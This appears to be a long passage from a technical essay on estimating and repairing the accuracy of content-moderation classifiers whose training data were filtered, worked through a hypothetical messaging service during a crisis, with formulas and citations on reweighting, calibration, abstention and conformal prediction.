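The usual method reuses the classifier's results on labelled data but counts some items more heavily than others. Each item's weight is the *density ratio*, which compares how common its features are in the two sets of data:

w(x) = share of crisis items with features x / share of labelled items with features x

Let *cᵢ* be 1 if the classifier labels item *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

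estimated crisis accuracy = Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

This assumes covariate shift, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the common assumption of methods for estimating performance without new labels.

When the only feature is the topic, evaluators can find the weights by counting. With full text, almost every message is unique, so they usually train a second classifier to tell crisis items from labelled ones. If η(x) is its probability that an item with features *x* came from the crisis, then, as Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, explain,

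w(x) = (number of labelled items / number of crisis items) × η(x) / (1 − η(x))

Under filter C, 460 of the 9,460 labelled messages are on the sensitive topic, compared with 4,000 of the 10,000 crisis messages. A sensitive message drawn from the two sets combined has an 89.7% chance of coming from the crisis, which gives it a weight of 8.2. An ordinary message has a weight of 0.63. The classifier correctly classified 98% of the ordinary messages and 87% of the surviving sensitive ones, so the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 87, or 93.6%. That is almost 19 points above the true figure of 74.8%, because weighting by topic doesn't restore the violations that the filter removed.

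Evaluators who know the retention rates can correct for this by weighting. One in ten violations on the sensitive topic survived, so they count each survivor ten times as much as a harmless message on the topic. The 60 surviving violations then represent 600 errors, alongside 400 correct answers. This gives 40% accuracy on the topic and 74.8% overall, which is exactly right. However, the retention rate has to be fairly accurate. Evaluators who believed it was 15% would estimate overall accuracy at 78.8%, and those who believed it was 5% would estimate 68.8%.

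Evaluators can also weight by features that the classifier never receives. If moderators removed messages because they contained certain phrases, weighting by phrase as well as topic would give the correct estimate without retention rates, as long as some messages with each phrase survived.

Large weights make an estimate less precise. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

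effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of the 9,460 messages that survive filter C is about 2,580 when evaluators weight by topic alone. It drops to about 940 when they add the retention rates, because 60 messages then carry 24% of the total weight. At 75% accuracy, 940 messages give a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and a test set a tenth as large would give nearly 9 points. The effective sample size measures only precision, and here it is much larger when evaluators weight by topic alone, even though that gives the wrong estimate.

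### When the crisis brings items with no past examples

Filter A removes every sensitive message, so the density ratio for these messages is 0.4 divided by zero. The classifier labels 98% of ordinary messages correctly, and these make up 60% of the crisis data. Its accuracy on the other 40% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy is between 58.8% and 98.8%. The width of this range equals the sensitive topic's share of crisis messages.

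Weighting the results by topic would hide the problem, because the labelled messages are all on ordinary topics and any weighted average of their results is 98%. If the second classifier uses the full text, it may instead give huge weights to the few ordinary messages that resemble sensitive ones, which leaves a very small effective sample size. Laghuvarapu and colleagues, who work on predicting the properties of molecules, deal with this by setting aside new molecules that have too little in common with the labelled ones and making claims only about the rest. The messaging service could likewise report 98% accuracy on ordinary topics and no figure for the sensitive one.

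Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the evaluators see that the classifier lets every sensitive message through, and experienced moderators are confident that between 30% and 80% of such messages break the rules, crisis accuracy must be between 66.8% and 86.8%. Labelling just 100 randomly chosen sensitive messages from the crisis would narrow the range much further, to about plus or minus 4 points on overall accuracy.

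A log of everything that went through the filter also sets limits on crisis accuracy. Under filter C, the log shows that between 6% and 60% of sensitive messages were violations, which puts crisis accuracy between 74.8% and 96.4%. The true accuracy is at the bottom of that range, so an evaluator who picked the middle would overestimate it by almost 11 points.

### Correcting for the shift and the missing labels together

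Ulichney and Coston developed a method for evaluating a model when the population has changed and the labels are selective. It estimates the *target risk*, the average loss that a finished model would have in its intended population. The loss can be any measure of error. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the target risk is the error rate.

The evaluators have features for everyone in the source population, where the model comes from, and for a sample of the target population. They have labels only for some of the source. The method requires four assumptions:

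| Assumption | Meaning for the messaging service | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on observables | Among messages with the same features, violations and harmless messages are equally likely to have labels | Filter C |
| Covariate shift | Messages with the same features are as likely to break the rules in the crisis as before | A word takes on a new meaning |
| Positivity | Every kind of message in the source had some chance of getting a label | Filter A |
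| Bounded likelihood ratio | No kind of message is more than a fixed number of times as common in the crisis as before | A wholly new kind of message |

Let *p*_S and *p*_T be the probabilities of given features in the source and target. *D* is 1 for an item with a label and 0 otherwise, π_S(x) is the chance that a source item with features *x* has a label, and *L* is the loss. Let μ(x) be the average loss among labelled source items with features *x*, and let E_S and E_T be averages over the source and target. Under the four assumptions,

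target risk = E_T[μ(X)] = E_S[ (p_T(X) / p_S(X)) × (D / π_S(X)) × L ]

The first expression predicts each target item's loss from its features and averages the predictions. The second averages the model's observed losses on the source, using one weight to adjust for the new population and another for the missing labels. Suppose a filter removes 54% of sensitive messages at random, leaving 46% with labels, and these messages are four times as common in the crisis. Each labelled sensitive message then counts 8.7 times (4 / 0.46), and the estimate is correct on average. Under filter C, which violates the first assumption, the same calculation gives an error rate of 6.4% instead of 25.2%.

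Evaluators have to estimate the predicted losses and the weights, and either may be wrong. Ulichney and Coston combine the two expressions in a *doubly robust* estimator. It adds the average predicted loss in the target to the weighted average, over the labelled source items, of the actual loss minus the predicted loss. They fit the predictions and weights on one part of the data and calculate the result on another, so that predictions aren't tested on the data used to fit them.

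For example, with the filter that removes messages at random, suppose the evaluators predict an error rate of 50% on the sensitive topic when the true rate is 60%. Their first estimate for the crisis is 21.2%. Among the labelled sensitive messages, errors are 10 points more common than predicted. The topic makes up 40% of the crisis, so the correction adds 4 points and gives the true figure of 25.2%. If the weights were also 10% too low, the correction would be 3.6 points and the estimate 24.8%. That is only 0.4 points too low, because the two mistakes multiply and the estimate misses just 10% of the 4-point correction.

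Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on records from an American database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three hospitals with different mixes of age and ethnicity. The patients' features were real, but Ulichney and Coston simulated the outcomes and decided which patients had labels, so they could calculate the true error. In the simulation, older patients had worse outcomes and were less likely to have labels, while the overall share with labels stayed near 30%.

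Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for the difference in patients overestimated the error, and its bias grew as labelling depended more on age. The methods were harder to rank by total error, which includes random variation. At one hospital, the method that corrected only for the difference in patients did about as well as their estimator, and at another, a method that corrected only for missing labels did. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

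They then used real laboratory results, such as signs of heart damage, which are in the records only if a doctor ordered the test. For a marker of strain on the heart, methods that ignored the change in patients gave much lower error estimates at two of the hospitals. Nobody knows what untested patients' results would have been, so the experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which method was right.

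A further set of simulations broke the assumptions one at a time. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label, as under filter C, every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew. The same happened under concept shift, when the relationship between features and outcomes changed. The new estimator still performed well when some kinds of item became much more common in the target, and even when one extreme of the source had no labels at all. That last result gives little reason to trust the estimator under filter A, where the missing labels concern 40% of the crisis data.

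### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Other methods use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its own answers. The simplest, *average confidence*, takes their mean as the estimate of accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated on the new data. Average confidence often beat more complicated estimators in their simulations of covariate shift, but they found the ranking "heavily case-dependent".

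One of those rival methods, *average thresholded confidence*, finds a confidence level that the classifier exceeds on a share of test items equal to its accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new items as the share of them above that level. The method needs a classifier with many levels of confidence. Under filter C, the messaging service's classifier has only two, 98% for ordinary messages and 87% for sensitive ones, so the method would estimate its accuracy in the crisis as either 60% or 100%.

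Average confidence gives 93.6%, the same wrong answer as weighting by topic and for the same reason. Under filter A, it could give 98%.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to correct the model's calibration before estimating its performance. They weight the labelled data to resemble the new data, then use it to refit how the model's scores map to true frequencies. In tests on American census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and model, their estimates were better than those of every other method they tried. They also prove that, for accuracy, the estimate's error can't exceed the calibration error that remains on the new data.

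Refitting doesn't help with filter C, because giving the surviving sensitive messages more weight doesn't change the share of them that are violations, which is 13%. In the crisis, sensitive messages make up 40% of all messages, and the model underestimates their violation rate by 47 points. The resulting calibration error is 18.8 points, which is exactly how much the estimate of 93.6% is too high.

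Recent tests suggest that these estimators are least reliable when rare items become common. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on image classifiers under 197 shifts. On average, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 6.64 points. When the test images came only from the two rarest of ten training categories, the error was 27.0 points. Adjusting confidence separately for each category reduced these errors to 5.81 and 21.7 points.

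The researchers created the rare categories by removing some of their examples from the training data, so the removal depended on the label. But they calibrated the estimators on data they had left intact, which a developer who only has filtered data couldn't do. The error could therefore be even larger in practice.

Artificial shifts may also make these methods look more accurate than they are. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) introduces an estimator and reports errors 30% to 70% lower than those of competing methods, with the biggest advantage under the most harmful shifts. The competing methods deteriorated more noticeably when the shifts were natural. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) studied models that classify items using the links between them, such as accounts in a social network. A correction based on standard accuracy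 estimators halved the calibration error under artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets. Calibration recovered on all five when Bahi supplied the ideal correction, so the problem was the accuracy estimate.

### Estimates from agreement between models

Evaluators can also train several models and estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on topics under filter C would both let every sensitive message through and agree on all the crisis data, so their estimated accuracy would be 100%.

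Agreement can also be highest on whichever answer is most common. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) had four language models label Bengali social media posts. All four agreed on 45% of posts in the catch-all category "Other", 30% of those about technology and none of those about the economy. On hatefulness and sarcasm, they almost always agreed that the feature was absent. A moderation service that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would place the most trust in the answer that a filter like C makes too common.

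Some methods can spot false agreement without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests a score based on two classifiers' margins, meaning how far each was from giving the other answer. With one type of classifier, the score ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a correct one 77% of the time, compared with 66% for a detector trained on labels from other datasets. But the score depends on wrong answers having smaller margins than right ones, and filter C makes the classifier fairly confident in its mistakes.

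Disagreement between models is more informative. A model trained without the filter would disagree with the filtered model on 40% of crisis messages. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 40%. The true rates are 17.2% and 25.2%, a total of 42.4%. The evaluators still wouldn't know which model was worse, but they would know that at least one had an error rate of 20% or more. A service with no crisis labels could therefore benefit from borrowing a model whose training data went through a different filter.

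### What unlabelled data can't settle

An evaluator may also want to know how many crisis messages break the rules. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show how much this estimate depends on what the evaluator assumes has stayed the same. One option is the *calibration curve*, the share of violations among items with a given score. Another is the distribution of scores within each label. For the messaging service, where scores depend only on the topic, these assumptions give the following estimates:

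| What supposedly stayed the same | Using unfiltered labels | Using labels from filter C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations on each topic | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Share of violations, and of harmless messages, that are on the sensitive topic | 49% | 173%, cut to 100% |

The true figure is 25.2%. In ordinary times, 77% of violations and 4% of harmless messages are on the sensitive topic. If those percentages stayed the same, the topic could reach 40% of all messages only if 49% of messages were violations. Under filter C, only 25% of the surviving violations are on the topic, so no share of violations could explain its growth to 40%.

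Wu and Resnick warn generally that assuming a stable calibration curve understates any real change, while assuming a stable distribution of scores within each label exaggerates it and can push estimates to 0% or 100%. They used labels from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on three platforms in each week of 2022, and different techniques gave different estimates for the same week. A more accurate classifier narrows these differences because the estimates depend less on which assumption is made.

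*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) develops an estimator for cases where neither assumption holds fully, but the estimator needs its own restrictions. The paper suggests collecting a small number of new labels as a next step.

### Dividing the fall once some labels arrive

Once annotators have labelled some crisis items, evaluators can measure the fall in accuracy directly and look for its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the fall into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels for the same inputs. To isolate the effect of the labels, they compare old and new accuracy on the same mix of inputs, which they call the shared distribution.

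Write A_old(mix) for the accuracy a classifier would have on a given mix of inputs if each kind of input kept its old label probabilities, and A_new(mix) for its accuracy with the new ones. Then:

fall in accuracy = [A_old(old mix) − A_old(shared mix)] + [A_old(shared mix) − A_new(shared mix)] + [A_new(shared mix) − A_new(new mix)]

The middle bracket is the effect of changed labels, and the outer two are the effect of changed inputs. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three brackets add up to the total fall in accuracy.

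Suppose that in the crisis, the sensitive topic grows to 40% of messages and becomes more heated, so that 80% of its messages break the rules instead of 60%. The model trained under filter C still lets everything through, and its accuracy falls 25.4 points, from 92.2% to 66.8%. With the crisis mix as the shared mix, changed inputs account for 17.4 of those points (from 92.2% to 74.8%), and changed labels account for the other 8.

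The split depends on which shared mix the evaluators choose:

| Shared mix | Share on the sensitive topic | Due to changed inputs | Due to changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10% | 23.4 points | 2 points |
| Cai and colleagues' default | 18% | 21.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Crisis | 40% | 17.4 points | 8 points |

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The crisis mix shows how much accuracy the service would regain if the topic calmed down but stayed just as popular. Cai and colleagues' default gives each kind of input a share proportional to pq/(p + q), where *p* and *q* are its old and new shares. It puts most weight on inputs common in both periods, where there are enough labels for a reliable comparison. They found that their conclusions didn't depend much on the exact formula, but in this example the label effect more than doubles when the crisis mix replaces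 the default. Evaluators should therefore report which mix they used.

The calculation doesn't need many crisis labels when the inputs fall into a few kinds. With 1,000 labelled sensitive messages from the unfiltered status quo and 100 from the crisis, the 8-point label effect would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. For more complex inputs, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two periods apart and use its probabilities as weights, much as in density-ratio weighting.

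A filter can distort this diagnosis. Developers who compared the crisis with their filtered test set, on which the model scored 97.5%, would see a fall of 30.7 points. Using the crisis mix, they would attribute 3.9 points to changed inputs and 26.8 to changed labels, although 18.8 of those 26.8 points come from the filter. Applying the retention rates to the filtered data first would remove this error. Under filter A, the two sets share only ordinary topics, so developers using this method would attribute the entire fall to unfamiliar inputs and miss the change in labels.

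Even when the fall in accuracy is correctly divided by type of shift, measuring how much of it the filter caused still requires a comparison with the reference model. The reference model flags every sensitive message, so the rise in violations from 60% to 80% would raise its crisis accuracy by 8 points and lower the filtered model's by 8 points.

The division is most useful for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues show this with models that predict from census data whether people have jobs. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to changed labels for the same inputs. The researchers knew this was because they had left education out of the data, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

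In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to people unlike any in the training data, and collecting examples from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, more of the loss came from kinds of people who appeared in the data. Reweighting the existing examples then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

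## Reducing the gap

The right remedy depends on what the training data still contain, as it did in Cai and colleagues' census experiments. If the data still include some items of the kind the filter removed, developers can make more use of them. If not, developers have to find examples elsewhere or stop the classifier from judging such items.

### Moving the cut-off

The cheapest repair leaves the classifier as it is and changes only the probability at which it flags a message. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction *r* of violations and all harmless messages. The odds of a violation in the filtered data are then *r* times the true odds, so a message is more likely than not to break the rules when its filtered odds are above *r*. As a probability, that is

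cut-off = r / (1 + r)

With a retention rate of 10%, the cut-off is 9.1%, which is low enough for the classifier trained under filter C to flag the whole sensitive topic and match the reference model's accuracy in the crisis. A service that considers a wrongful removal twice as bad as a missed violation should flag a message only when the true odds of a violation are above 2, so its cut-off would be 16.7%. The classifier gives sensitive messages only a 13% chance of being violations, so the service would not flag them.

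This works because filter C gave the classifier the wrong base rate for the topic. Changing the cut-off can't make up for features the classifier never learned, because it doesn't change how the messages are ranked. If the classifier gives every sensitive message the same score, the service can flag all of them or none. Labelling 90% of those messages correctly from their wording would add 12 points of crisis accuracy, but no cut-off can provide that gain. Under filter A, which removes the whole topic, a classifier may give every message a 2% chance of being a violation. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would then flag all 10,000 messages, and accuracy would be 25.2%.

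### Giving the survivors more weight

Developers can also retrain the classifier with more weight on the surviving violations. Under filter C, 60 violations survive on the sensitive topic. If each counts ten times, they outweigh the 400 harmless messages by 600 to 400, and the classifier flags the topic. A fairly rough estimate of the retention rate is enough, because any estimate below 15% gives the surviving violations enough weight to restore the right decision.

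Weighting increases variance. Each survivor represents ten messages, so one wrong label counts as ten. In a collection a tenth of the size, about 6 of the 60 violations would survive, alongside 40 harmless messages. There is a 27% chance that four or fewer would survive, in which case even a tenfold weight wouldn't give them a majority. In the full collection, the equivalent chance is below 1%. Weighting also can't recover a coded phrase that appears in none of the survivors.

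The filtered test set gives the repaired classifier a lower score than the faulty one, so it can't be used to check the repair. Weighting the test set is better, but an error in the assumed retention rate would affect both training and testing. Labeling some sensitive messages from the crisis is a more independent check. The old and new classifiers disagree on every such message, so a random sample of 200 would show an advantage of about 20 ± 14 points for the new one. With 100 messages, the margin would be 19 points, barely smaller than the advantage.

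### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Weights matter when a classifier has to get some training items wrong, because they determine which errors add most to the training loss. A large network can often fit every item, including all 60 surviving violations. Once its error on each violation is close to zero, weighting the violations ten times as heavily adds little to the loss.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early on, but after enough training most of them no longer noticeably changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions.

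They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune it for three or four passes through the data, but the models with more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. A moderation service that follows the usual practice may therefore stop training while the weights still affect the model.

Later work supports this finding and helps to explain it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave it a mathematical basis. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early benefit using images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70.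 In their simplified model of a network,

time to learn a distinction ∝ 1 / (σ × λ)

where σ measures how strongly the distinction shows in the training labels and λ is the effect of the weights. When common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, σ is about three times as large for distinctions among the common classes. Suitable weights cancel this advantage, but the network ends up in the same place with or without them.

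Developers can avoid the problem by retraining only a network's last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights still work there but often need to be heavier than the class frequencies suggest. Let π be the rare class's share of the examples and δ the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of examples. For one type of training loss and idealised data, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

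weight = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)

For a rare class that makes up 10% of the data and a last layer with 100 features, the weight that equalises the error rates is 9.4 with 10,000 examples and 17 with 1,000. With 500 or fewer, no finite weight equalises them. In tests on photographs, the formula roughly predicted how the best weight changed with sample size when the researchers counted only the few features that carried most of the variation. Equal error rates and high accuracy are different goals, so a service should test these weights before using them.

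A service that trains the whole network can discard harmless messages instead. If it keeps all 60 surviving violations on the sensitive topic but only 40 of the 400 harmless messages, it restores the true 60% rate, even when weighting has no effect on the network. However, this discards 360 real examples. Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting gave lower error rates than discarding when only the last layer was trained.

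### Keeping removed items in a restricted store

Filter A leaves no messages to weight, but the service may still have the ones the filter removed. It could keep them in a store that only a few people can open, and use them only to train and test the classifier. Even a small store would help. If annotators labelled 100 random messages from it, there would be a 97% chance that most were violations, which is enough for the classifier to get the decision on the topic right. The classifier would need many more to learn which wording breaks the rules.

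Language model developers also worry that a model trained on text they would normally filter out will reproduce it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to prevent this. Near the end of training a small open model, OLMo 1B, the researchers replaced about 5% of the remaining text with Reddit documents that the toxicity filter used by the model's developers would have rejected. The model received the toxic passages as input, but in one version the researchers never trained it to predict them. In another, they penalised it for giving those words a high probability.

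Both versions recognised toxic comments better than either a model trained without the Reddit text or one trained normally on all of it, and they wrote less toxic text than the second model. Adding only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit didn't improve recognition, so the toxic passages seem to have been necessary.

The method may not suit every subject. Rathi and Radford's milder token filter, which works in much the same way, slightly reduced correct refusals of health questions. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues' models learned facts about invented people and things while avoiding their names, which would be a drawback in a filter meant to remove weapons knowledge. For that subject, it is safer to train a separate screening model on the removed text and keep it private, while still training the public model on filtered data.

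A restricted store can defeat the purpose of the filter. Someone who deletes a message usually expects it to be gone, and privacy law may require the service to erase every copy. Possessing some material, such as images of child abuse, is a crime in many countries. A collection of messages about a protest would be valuable to the police or a thief. Removing names and setting a deletion date reduce these risks but don't eliminate them. If the service can't keep the messages, it can at least record how many it removed by topic and label, since those counts give the retention rates.

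### Borrowed and synthetic examples

When people censor themselves, they never send the messages, so the service has nothing to store. Data from another source can sometimes help, as Twitter posts did in Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship. The main danger is that the other source has different users or rules. If only 45% of sensitive messages broke the rules on the service that supplied the data, a classifier using only the topic would learn to let them all through, and the service using it would gain nothing from the added data.

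The open web has plenty of harmful text, but it needs labels before a classifier can learn from it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label web pages and trained a smaller classifier on about 253,000 of them. The labels distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that are harmful themselves, a distinction that is lost when a topic filter removes both. The classifier found 81% of the toxic pages in the test set, and 88% of the pages it flagged were toxic. However, the same automatic method labelled the test pages, so these figures measure agreement with that method. Before relying on a classifier like this, a service should test it on a few hundred of its own messages.

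Developers can also generate examples, but a generator that imitates filtered data has the same gaps. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of standard generators for tables of data, which aim to match a source that may be out of date. The paper steers its own generator towards patterns that predict the label in several parts of the training data. Under filter A, no part of the data contains a sensitive message, so even this generator would have no direct evidence about the topic.

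A general language model can instead write examples based on its own training data. *Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (2025) asked GPT-4o to write tweets for each category of request or offer of help. The first results were repetitive and robotic, but naming real disasters, such as the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, made them more realistic. Naming a new crisis wouldn't help in the same way, because the model's training data has no record of it. The model may also refuse to write violations, or write them badly because its developers filtered its training data.

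Synthetic violations should be paired with harmless examples that resemble them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier that screens requests to AI systems, warns that training on a lot of harmful text and too little ordinary text makes a classifier flag too much. The classifier's training data therefore includes generated requests that resemble harmful ones but are harmless, such as innocent role-play. If the messaging service added only violations on the sensitive topic, its classifier could learn that the topic itself breaks the rules.

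Synthetic messages can also be used to test systems before a disaster. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) generated tweets about earthquake damage to test whether AI systems could locate them and judge how serious the damage was. Such tests can expose obvious failures, but good results on synthetic tweets don't guarantee good results on real ones.

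### Labelling in the first hours

Messages from the crisis itself match it best, and only they capture words whose meaning has just changed. At 20 seconds a message, one person could label 100 in about half an hour. The sample has to be random among messages on the sensitive topic. Reviewing only the messages that the classifier flags would be useless under filter C, because the classifier flags none.

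A few hundred labels may be too few to retrain a large classifier. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a smaller *audit model*, which predicts whether the old classifier is right about each item. This is an easier task, and when there are only two classes, the predictions can also be used to correct the old classifier. If the audit model predicts that the old classifier is correct on only 40% of sensitive messages, the opposite answer would be correct on the other 60%. The audit model can use features that the old classifier ignored, so it can do more than change the cut-off.

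The service should keep some of the new labels for testing. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that may receive a labelled batch after each change in its data. The system keeps an update only if accuracy improves on the new data without getting worse on the old. The messaging service would likewise test each update on both ordinary and crisis messages, because an update suited to the protests could make the classifier less accurate once they end.

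### Declining to judge

Until labels arrive, the service can withhold the classifier's answers where they are likely to be wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses two standard measures for this, *coverage* (the share of items the classifier answers) and *selective risk* (its error rate on those items). If the service withholds answers on the sensitive topic, coverage in the crisis is 60% and selective risk is 2%, or 98% accuracy on the items answered.

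Moderators still have to check the other 4,000 messages, which would take about 22 hours at 20 seconds each. If the moderators were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be 96.8%. A service without enough moderators has to choose between delaying messages and letting them through unchecked. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) therefore doesn't count a system as a success if it passes everything to people, even though such a system makes no errors of its own.

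Abstaining also avoids a theoretical limit. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee good answers on every new item. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises later work showing that guarantees become possible when a classifier can decline some items.

The practical difficulty is deciding which ones. Heng and Soh show that the best score for ranking items is

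p(features | classifier is right) / p(features | classifier is wrong)

They estimate it partly by comparing an item's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. Under filter C, even the classifier's own confidence ranks the topics correctly, at 98% for ordinary messages and 87% for sensitive ones, but the 87% is far above its accuracy on them. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the service will hand over every sensitive message, and with a threshold of 80%, it will hand over nothing. Under filter A, confidence may give no warning.

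Detectors of unfamiliar items often rely on the classifier's confidence or its internal signals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither shows whether an item is new. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its internal signals could pick out dogs. Its AUC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training task didn't require telling cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned to do it.

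The messaging service would do better with a separate detector that uses the text itself, for example one trained to tell crisis messages from older ones. The detector needs no violation labels, and checking it takes only a sample of messages that people have sorted by topic. But it wouldn't solve the problem with filter C, because harmless messages on the topic are already familiar. In that case, the service has to hand over the topic because it knows that the filter distorted the labels.

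### Prediction sets where the data overlap

*Conformal prediction* lets a classifier give a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Developers take labelled items that they didn't use for training and score how badly each true label fits the classifier's output. For a 90% target, they choose a cut-off so that 90% of those scores fall at or below it. A new item then gets every label that scores at or below the cut-off. On average, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, provided the new items come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In this field, *coverage* means the percentage of sets that contain the true label, not the share of items answered.

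A wider set can still be useful when there are many categories. A relief agency given "injured people or a request for help" knows roughly whom to send. But if there are only two labels, a set containing both is the same as declining to judge. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes a similar point about numerical predictions, whose ranges can meet the target but be too wide to inform a decision.

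The guarantee also holds only on average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of a population, which can meet a 90% target by covering everyone it has seen and nobody else. In their experiments, standard conformal prediction met its target overall but fell short on items that were hard for the old model. With 200 to 5,000 new labels, their audit model widened the sets mainly for those items. Retraining gave larger sets and, at small sample sizes, didn't distinguish hard items from easy ones. The shifted items made up only 10% of the new data in their main tests, but results on photographs were similar at 40%.

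When there are no new labels, developers can weight the old ones to resemble the new data, using the density ratio. The method of Laghuvarapu and colleagues chooses these weights directly, so that the weighted old items match the new ones on a large set of averages, and caps each weight. Its selective version also chooses which new items to keep. It drops those with too little in common with the old data, then calculates the weights and the cut-off again for the rest. Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

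|actual coverage − target| ≤ B × mismatch + 2ε + c / √(effective sample size)

The mismatch is the remaining difference between the weighted old items and the new ones. *B* and ε depend on how well the chosen averages capture the classifier's errors, and *c* is about 6.2 at 95% confidence. Dropping items without close matches reduces the mismatch and avoids extreme weights, which raises the effective sample size. But the limit is loose enough that, with an effective sample size of 2,580, the last term alone allows an error of 12 points.

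The method was tested on five drug discovery tasks. The new data were the 15% of molecules least like the average one, and the selective version kept half of them. The table shows how far actual coverage was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

| Task | No correction | Weights from a classifier | Matched weights, all molecules | Matched weights, half the molecules |
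|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Entering the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Harm to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocking HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The selective version did best on every task, but it has no guarantee for the molecules it dropped, so part of its advantage may come from facing an easier test. On one task it was still 21 points off. Always keeping half the messages could also cause trouble in a crisis. Under filter A, the service could keep half the messages without including any sensitive ones while the topic makes up 40% of them. If the topic grew to 70%, at least two fifths of the kept messages would be sensitive.

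The method also assumes covariate shift, which filter C violates. With weights based on topic and a coverage target of 90%, every message at the service would get a prediction set containing only "harmless", because that label accounts for 93.6% of the weighted data. In the crisis, those sets would contain the true label only 74.8% of the time.

### Choosing a remedy

A service may need several remedies in turn. It could hand the sensitive topic to moderators on the first day, use their decisions as labels, and let the classifier take over once it passes a test on messages it hasn't seen.

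| What the filter did | Remedy | What it needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed items at random within each topic, but kept some | Collect more data the same way | Time, and evidence that removal ignored the label | Label a sample of removed items |
| Removed violations at one rate on all topics (filter B) | Move the cut-off | The retention rates and calibrated probabilities | Compare accuracy on unfiltered items |
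| Removed violations at different rates by topic (filter C) | Weight the survivors, or discard harmless items on the topic | A retention rate for each topic and label, and varied survivors | Label 200 or more random items on the topic |
| Left too few violations to show how they differ from harmless items | Add stored items or new labels | Legal access, or annotators | Test whether the classifier ranks items within the topic better |
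| Removed a whole topic, but copies exist (filter A) | Use a restricted store | Permission, security and a deletion date | Hold back part of the store for testing |
| Stopped people from writing the items | Borrow or generate examples, then label crisis items | A similar source, and annotators ready to start | Test on the service's own crisis items |
| Left no usable examples, and none are available yet | Decline to judge, and pass items to people | A way to recognise the topic, and enough moderators | Report the share answered along with the accuracy |
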